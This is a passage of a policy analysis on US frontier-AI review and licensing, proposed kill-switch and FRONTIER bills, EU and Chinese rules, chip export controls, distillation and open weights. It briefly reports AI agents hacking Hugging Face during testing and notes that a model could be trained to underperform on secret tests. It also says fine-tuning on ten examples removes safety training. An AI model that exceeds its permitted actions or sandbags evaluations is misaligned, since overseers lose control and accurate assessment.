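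Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies conduct the review. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it.

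Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this last provision to refer to the developer's own employees. If that is right, the framework does more than delay the launch, because companies often use new models internally long before selling them. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to launch, and by then staff may have been using them for months.

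The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them once they are released. This is odd from a security point of view, because nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Including them would be difficult for the administration because many of the strongest are Chinese, and Moonshot AI is unlikely to submit its next model to the NSA voluntarily, but that doesn't explain why the framework also excludes American models.

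### Is it a licence?

A licence normally means that an activity is illegal without permission. No law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, so the White House is right in the narrow sense.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner, describes the Anthropic order as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. By its account, the administration now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and together these powers amount to a licensing system. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, has a similar complaint. He told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

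OpenAI's behaviour fits this account. It said publicly that it did not want a limited preview, but two weeks after its main rival lost its best products overnight, it agreed to one. The threat was probably not its only reason. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order, and a company worried about misuse might choose a cautious launch anyway. But Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to see that the government had "approved" the model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no approval exists. For the few companies at the frontier, the system works much like licensing, but without the deadlines, written reasons and appeals that a licensing law would usually provide.

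### The case for private, voluntary review

Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy. One told Axios that just because things are unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but there are better arguments for secrecy than that.

A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do badly on them, or to refuse those requests but still answer similar ones. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from the tests which attacks the NSA thinks a model can carry out. Companies will hand over unreleased models more readily if officials promise to protect trade secrets, as the order requires. A voluntary scheme can also start quickly and change as models change. The agencies had theirs ready in 60 days, while Congress has spent years on AI bills without passing one on the release of frontier models.

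These arguments support keeping the test questions secret, but they are weaker for keeping the rest of the framework secret. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant who accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, points out that export rules have long published their thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Developers could therefore work out in advance whether the rules applied to them. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests doing the same for AI by publishing the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. Knowing how long a review may last or how a company can contest the result seems unlikely to help a spy.

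The public is also getting less information. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Favouritism, incumbents and legal authority

The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use secret access decisions to reward friends. In its hypothetical examples, the Republican National Committee becomes a trusted partner before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not, or the government delays one company's model while a rival backed by the president's family goes ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but Judge Lin's August ruling on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic makes the fear of favouritism plausible. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest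 officials to show that they have treated everyone alike.

The complaint about large companies has stronger evidence behind it. Three of the biggest developers commented on the draft, while the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. These companies avoid a month's delay by being outside the framework, but some told Nolan that being outside could still hurt them, because a hospital or a bank may prefer a model that looks "government-approved", and companies that publish weights do not know whether they could submit a model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot find out what the criteria are, who the trusted partners are or the reasoning behind any result. The Malaysian engineer's employer has the same problem, since nobody has said whether a foreign manufacturer can be a trusted partner.

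Some critics also say that the administration lacks legal authority. The president does not need a statute to ask a company to cooperate, and De Mooy accepts that an executive order can set up a voluntary scheme. If a company refused, the government would need a power that Congress has already granted, such as the disputed export-control powers it used against Anthropic, or the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. No court will examine whether officials could force companies to take part as long as they all agree to do so.

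### What Congress might do instead

Two bills introduced on 23 July would give officials a clear power to stop a model, along with limits on its use. Neither would require permission for an ordinary release.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is mainly about models already in use. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. It would therefore not cover a new company with a dangerous model and few customers. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. Companies could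 appeal, which would have left Anthropic much better off in June. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, a company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, the Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could seek court review within 60 days.

The FRONTIER Act, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. It would set developers' duties according to their size and license independent organisations to check their work. It also covers unreleased models. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days. Final orders would last up to 90 days but could be renewed, according to PolicyRisk, so the Secretary might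 keep a model off the market for a long time. The same summary says the bill would stop states from adding their own rules for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model using the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, but it also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning. This partly fixes a weakness of the 2025 rule on weights. Officials would probably have struggled to hold back GPT-5.6 under this bill, because OpenAI's tests had not produced a complete browser attack.

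Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, where people can see and question its decisions. The NSA's tests are worth using because it knows far more about hacking than the Commerce Department does. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks as part of its work and may want the best models for itself, which is a good reason to let someone else make the final decision.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer to a true licence. Nobody could deploy a model above 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system, so the bill would close the gap the White House left. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

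Any compulsory review needs a rule for what happens when the government is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing under which a developer could release its model once a deadline passed, and CAISI could not block it. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through without proper review. If there were no deadline, the same staff shortage would keep models off the market. De Mooy favours release by default, unless the government cites a specific legal power to take more time. That seems the better arrangement, because it puts the burden of seeking more time on officials.

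### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

The companies have proposals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This waiting period would move the important decision to before public release, when a model could already be speeding up AI research inside the company.

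David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry's leading companies control the rules meant to restrain them. The objection has some force, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators much more easily than a start-up can. Limiting the duties to the few largest developers would answer much of the objection. The objection also applies at least as well to the existing framework, which those companies read in draft and their smaller rivals have never seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that helped lead the call for publication, uses a similar argument to support regulation. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should set binding standards because companies that benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules.

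### The European and Chinese rules

The European Union lets developers release models without prior approval. Under its AI Act of 2024, a model trained on more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties. The Commission can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and under the Act's timetable its power to fine developers began in August 2026. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public criteria with the classified American tests.

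China controls public AI services more tightly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public complete both before launch. The assessment focuses heavily on political content, so passing it is weak evidence of whether a model can hack. The measures also exempt organisations that do not serve the public in mainland China, so a manufacturer can use a model on its own production line without filing.

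| System | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Published reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Classified tests of hacking ability | NSA director decides which models are covered; the developer formally decides on release | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None required | None in the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm from a model in use | Secretary of Homeland Security | Five days to answer a petition | Notice to affected users where practicable | Petition, then court |
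| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | Written finding | Provides for review |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer at release; the Commission can restrict later | Two weeks to notify; no waiting period | Public list of covered models | EU courts |
| China's filing system | Public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | None in the 2023 measures | Public list of filed services | None in the 2023 measures |

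Only the European and Chinese systems are law. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Any of the American bills not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse. The White House still relies on voluntary promises. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as continued self-regulation.

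## Can restrictions hold against copying and rival models?

Licences, reviews and filters govern what American companies do with their own models, but they do not stop others from acquiring the same abilities. If a Chinese laboratory or a ransomware gang cannot use Claude Mythos 5.2, a rival company may still develop a model as good, and a developer may publish the weights of one. Somebody may also train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, or steal the stronger one's weights. A restriction therefore delays the spread of these abilities, and the length of the delay depends partly on how close other developers already are.

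### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers measure the lag by counting the months between the best closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight or Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI has done this with an index that combines many general benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The open-weight average is shorter, even though the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, probably partly because Meta, an American company, published models close to the frontier in 2024.

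Both estimates predate Mythos Preview. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. This is a forecast of what chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could do, not a measurement. A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable guess for late 2026.

The lag also varies with the task. According to Anthropic, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify, so there was no lag for that work. On harder tasks, the lag may be longer than the averages suggest, because developers tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks.

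A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model seven months behind the leader can complete tasks only about a third as long.

The closest follower may be another American company's closed model. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken over its simulated company network 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Withholding one American company's model has little lasting effect unless its American rivals withhold theirs too, which helps to explain why officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

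### Developing a rival on rented chips

A company that wants to develop a frontier model independently needs skilled staff, a lot of data and thousands of chips working together for weeks. Chips have been the hardest of these for Chinese laboratories to get since the United States began restricting them in 2022. The laboratories can use Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, or smuggle in American ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network, since broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

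Renting chips abroad is easier. A laboratory in Beijing can send its training program and data over the internet to a data centre in Indonesia, train the model there, and download the finished weights without any chip entering China. Since 2009 BIS had treated rented computing power, like remotely used software, as outside the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that no one could ship to it without a licence.

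In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI of acquiring restricted Nvidia chips, not just renting them. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

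If Moonshot bought the servers, somebody very likely broke the export rules. If it only rented the chips, the Thai part of the accusation is weaker, given what BIS had told companies for 17 years. The November rule includes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Beijing also hinders its own laboratories. Moonshot had to get round Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

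### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule has two main parts.

The first part applies worldwide. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The chip supplier must get the licence, not the Chinese customer.

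Under the second part, a supplier now needs a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for countries it lists for security, missile or arms-embargo reasons.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or a few hundred of the newest chips.

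This is a sensible place to draw the line. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that American rules have used to define a frontier model. They could still run a finished model for many ordinary customers.

A Chinese laboratory might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share work as a single system. The first stage of training usually needs linked data centres because the chips constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide between sites, and so are some later stages of training, in which many copies of a model practise on different problems. The rule should therefore slow the creation of new models more than the use of existing ones.

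The rule's effect also depends on whether suppliers know who they are really serving. A note published alongside The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A seller who sees only the middleman's name may not realise that it needs a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one, so the rule will not have its full effect before then.

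### Early signs of delay

Moonshot reacted to the rule in the week that BIS announced it by dropping a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That sum would have rented about 2,200 Nvidia B300s for a year at the late-October price of $7.72 an hour per chip. By late November the price had fallen by 7 per cent, and Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones.

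People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that the company normally leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Business Times also reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights. One source said the new chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent has also delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year.

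This evidence is early, and much of it is predictions by unnamed people. Z.AI was already late when the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused the whole delay. Developers can also make up for some of the missing chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size. If so, the design offsets much of the shortage, though American companies can adopt such designs too.

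### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else catches up with that developer at once. A gang that could never train a frontier model needs only one company, anywhere, to release a strong enough one. The gang has to wait for that company to build the model, and then for as long as the company keeps the weights private.

After a large model is published, the main obstacle to running it is the cost of the chips it needs. But developers also publish much smaller models, and free programs such as Ollama run compressed versions of them on an ordinary computer. These smaller models are weaker, so an attacker with a laptop waits longer for a given capability than one with a large budget.

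Fine-tuning can easily remove the safeguards that developers train into a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to both an open-weight model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The provider of a hosted model can screen the examples that customers submit or stop offering fine-tuning, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't do either.

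### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation saves a developer some of the work of working out how to make a model good at something. In its original form, the student model learns from the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible next word, as well as from the finished answer. Customers of a hosted service normally see only the words the teacher chose, so each answer gives them less information and they need many more answers.

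Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The post, published in February, also accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on users in China. Fortune (2026) places the accusation in a long argument over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

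In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two totals cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. Either the traffic rose sharply after the letter or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories in all, including Xiaomi's.

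Though large for a website, these numbers are small for AI training. If each answer had 1,000 tokens (an assumed length), 151 million answers would contain 151 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the tokens used in the first stage of training a leading model. Even at $125 per million tokens, the price of Mythos Preview's output, they would cost about $19 million, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model from scratch. A distiller also needs chips, because it still has to train a good base model first.

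### The replies and the American response

Alibaba had not replied to Anthropic's June accusation when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to the use of fake accounts. Outsiders mostly have to take its word about those accounts, because it holds the logs and decides which accounts belong to whom.

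In his July post about Moonshot, Kratsios also said the company had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He said legitimate distillation was fair but covert copying was theft. Moonshot had little time to do this. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, so it had been on sale for at most about three weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it can't have relied on them for most of the training. It might also have used older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

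The best evidence that distillation matters is that Chinese developers have reportedly slowed as it became harder. One of the people who described Z.AI's delay blamed it partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and The Business Times credits OpenAI and Anthropic with slowing Chinese development more widely. Kratsios and the senators can add pressure, but so far the two companies have done much of the practical work of preventing distillation.

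Providers can limit how many questions an account asks, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, check who owns a customer and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is better training material than the answer alone. All of these measures can affect honest customers. On the busiest day, the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 850 exchanges each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person could keep up that rate, but a company that uses Claude to check every part on a production line might easily exceed it.

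Filters on dangerous requests also make copying harder. If Fable passes a hacking question to a weaker model, a distiller doesn't get Fable's answer. This protection is incomplete because a distiller can still use harmless programming tasks to copy Fable's general skill with code, which is where Anthropic says its models' hacking ability comes from.

### Theft

Theft is potentially the quickest way around restrictions, because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including anything that filters normally hide, and needs only enough chips to run it. It is also the hardest to predict, since there was no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025 and successful spies would have every reason to keep quiet. Only security at the developer and at the cloud companies holding copies can slow it.

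### How long does a restriction last?

A simple invented model shows how the routes interact. Suppose a company withholds a new ability, and rivals would need eight months to develop it independently but only five to distil it from related models on sale. The restriction lasts only as long as the quickest remaining route:

length of restriction = the shortest of the times that the open routes take

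In this example, the restriction would last five months, or eight if providers stopped distillation completely. Suppose a chip rule slowed independent development from eight months to 12.

| Measures taken | Independent development | Distillation | Restriction lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Distillation stopped | 8 months | Closed | 8 months |
| Chip rule only | 12 months | 5 months | 5 months |
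| Both | 12 months | Closed | 12 months |

The chip rule adds no delay by itself, because rivals can still distil the ability in five months. If distillation is stopped, the rule adds four months. In reality the routes are less separate, because distillers also need chips and most laboratories combine distillation with their own research. A chip rule would therefore probably slow both routes. But the example shows why a government that controls chips also has reason to care about fake accounts.

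Theft of a model's weights can cut short the delay that restrictions create. If thieves had a 2 per cent chance of success each month, they would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting the weights within eight months. A company that extends the delay by closing other routes also has to protect its weights for longer.

The delay also depends on who is seeking the ability. A state laboratory that distils it in five months might keep the result secret, so criminals would have to wait longer. If the laboratory published the weights two months later, they would wait seven months. If an American rival began selling a similar model to the public after three weeks, as happened in April, criminals who could get past that model's safeguards would have little need for the other routes.

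### Does closing access only hide the danger?

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that measuring delay misses some of the harm a restriction can do. People who lose access to a model turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own machines, where nobody monitors what they do. A restriction could then leave the risk much the same but harder to see.

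Gomes supports this with the chip-smuggling case and a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade bans, but neither shows what attackers do when a company withholds its strongest model. The smugglers wanted chips, and the office workers were presumably using well-known hosted services whose providers could still see their requests.

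Other evidence fits the argument better. The attackers that Britain's NCSC described in November used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the hackers were using Claude. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider could have noticed.

Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives", meaning restriction that leaves users no supervised form of access. The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 came close to that for 18 days, although Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. Normally, the public can use Fable 5.2 through filters and security workers can apply for Mythos 5.2, so most honest users have little reason to go elsewhere. Those who do leave will include a higher share of people with something to hide, but they have to use a weaker model.

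Gomes proposes building supervision into the chips. A tamper-resistant part would keep a signed record of large training runs, and a chip that missed its regular check-in would lose some of its functions. He accepts that chips already in use, which include the ones smugglers and their customers have now, would remain outside the scheme for years.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that if a danger moves somewhere less visible five months later, there may be much less left to attack. Five months is a long time for the developers of a browser or a large cloud service, but volunteer projects patch flaws more slowly. In roughly the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, their maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. At that pace, fixing the rest would have taken about nine more months, longer than either the five or the eight months in the example.

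The reply is weakest for machines that people rarely update. The Malaysian engineer's factory may run controllers that nobody can patch without stopping production, and some manufacturers no longer release patches for old equipment. An eight-month delay would not fix those machines, but it would give her employer time to disconnect them from the internet, if somebody tells the company which ones are at risk.

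## Does withholding models protect an industrial lead?

A delay of five or eight months may be long enough to patch a browser, but it is less clear that the delay helps a country's manufacturers and laboratories stay ahead of foreign ones.

One strategy, denial, is to reserve the best models for domestic firms and close allies, so that their research and production advance faster than their competitors'. The opposite strategy, diffusion, is to sell the models widely. Foreign revenue pays for better models, and customers build so much on the seller's technology that switching becomes expensive. Under denial, a company in Malaysia has to use an older model while a competitor in Ohio uses the newest. Diffusion lets both companies use the newest model, and both pay an American company for it.

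### What each strategy assumes

Withholding a model protects an industrial lead only if the model is much better than anything competitors can get elsewhere, domestic firms put it to use before rivals catch up, and the lost sales don't slow the developer down.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the official case in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Dario Amodei has made the strongest argument about AI itself. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek defending chip controls, he wrote that AI systems may eventually help build better ones, so a country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He has also proposed sharing AI's benefits with countries that join a democratic coalition.

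The case for diffusion depends on customers being unable to leave easily, trusting the supply to continue, and not learning enough from the product to replace the seller. Diffusion's best-known advocate is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called the chip controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had helped cut his company's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but Howard Lutnick made a similar argument that July, saying the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Lutnick wanted to sell them only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and eleven months later he signed the order against Fable 5.

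### The American export programme

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a programme to promote exports of American AI. Under the programme, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. According to the think tank CEPA, Trump's early AI policy aimed to make American technology indispensable.

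The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme by July 2026, three times as many as it expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November it chose 33 consortia, whose members get priority in export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). (The department now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) Applications for help with particular deals were due to open on 30 November (财联社, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026), so it is too early to judge the programme by its sales.

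Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the program might only approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The large number of applications doesn't show whether this is the case, since companies may badly need the government's help, or they may apply because priority reviews are worth having and applying takes little effort.

The same department both promotes and restricts these exports. BIS extended chip licensing to Malaysia in the same week that the department announced the consortia. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to sell finished services from American-run data centres while keeping chips and weights out of foreign hands. Customers would pay for American technology and depend on it, and the US government could still cut off their access.

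The spread of American models depends on customers believing that they can safely build on them, and the Fable 5 shutdown gave customers a reason to doubt it. At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, but CEPA points out that Washington could grant or remove this privilege at will.

### China's draft controls

China has mostly chosen to spread its models widely. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, contrasts American laboratories' bet on computing power with China's emphasis on open models and rapid deployment across its economy.

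In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce and science ministries published a milder draft on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, including 23 that concern AI. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

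| Treatment | Main AI items |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Models trained on China's "core data"; advanced agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure; AI that generates and mutates malicious software |
| Licence required | Models trained on "important data"; models that pass any one of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten; AI-assisted searches for software flaws; advanced chip design; technology for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips |
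| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; joint research |
| Not covered | Use through an API, app or website; lightweight versions on a user's own device; technology already public |

According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts selling or licensing the technology to foreigners, giving them control of the company that owns it, and installing an unpublished model on computers abroad. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights but is exempt because anyone can already download it. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from Baidu, is just as large and has no such exemption. Baidu could sell the Malaysian engineer access over the internet, but would need a licence to install the model in her factory.

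Beijing wants to prevent cases like that of Manus, whose developers built an AI agent in China, moved the company's headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell the company to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine, says it is not aimed at any country, and says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malware to attack critical infrastructure. But fear of malware cannot explain why the same draft restricts ways of making solar cells, in which China leads the world. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says the list helps stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology. China would let the world use its models while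 protecting the knowledge needed to make them.

The draft also gives officials a chance to stop an open release, because companies have to register before exporting a listed technology. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with control. Approval looks easy for now, but the automatic licences leave Beijing free to change its mind. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

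### What did chip controls do to Chinese AI?

Chip controls are the longest test so far of whether denying access to technology protects a lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that denial failed, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. By July 2026, evaluators ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026).

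This is good evidence that the controls did not stop Chinese progress, but weaker evidence that China can manage without American chips. The White House says Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for K3. DeepSeek optimised its breakthrough models of early 2025 for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the American rules, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Some of the progress critics cite therefore came from chips the controls allowed or failed to stop.

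Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely without the controls. Reuters credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead so far, and the delays at Moonshot and Z.AI after the November chip rule also suggest that the controls helped.

China's chip industry was still far behind after three years. According to Stanford figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, American firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 per cent. These shares appear to be based on who designed the chips rather than who uses them, so they would include Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres. Huawei's share was small but growing.

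The Chinese government is now willing to accept worse chips to support domestic suppliers. After the US government allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials discouraged laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips available to them. US export controls probably strengthened the case for this policy, because it is risky to build an industry on chips that the US government can withhold.

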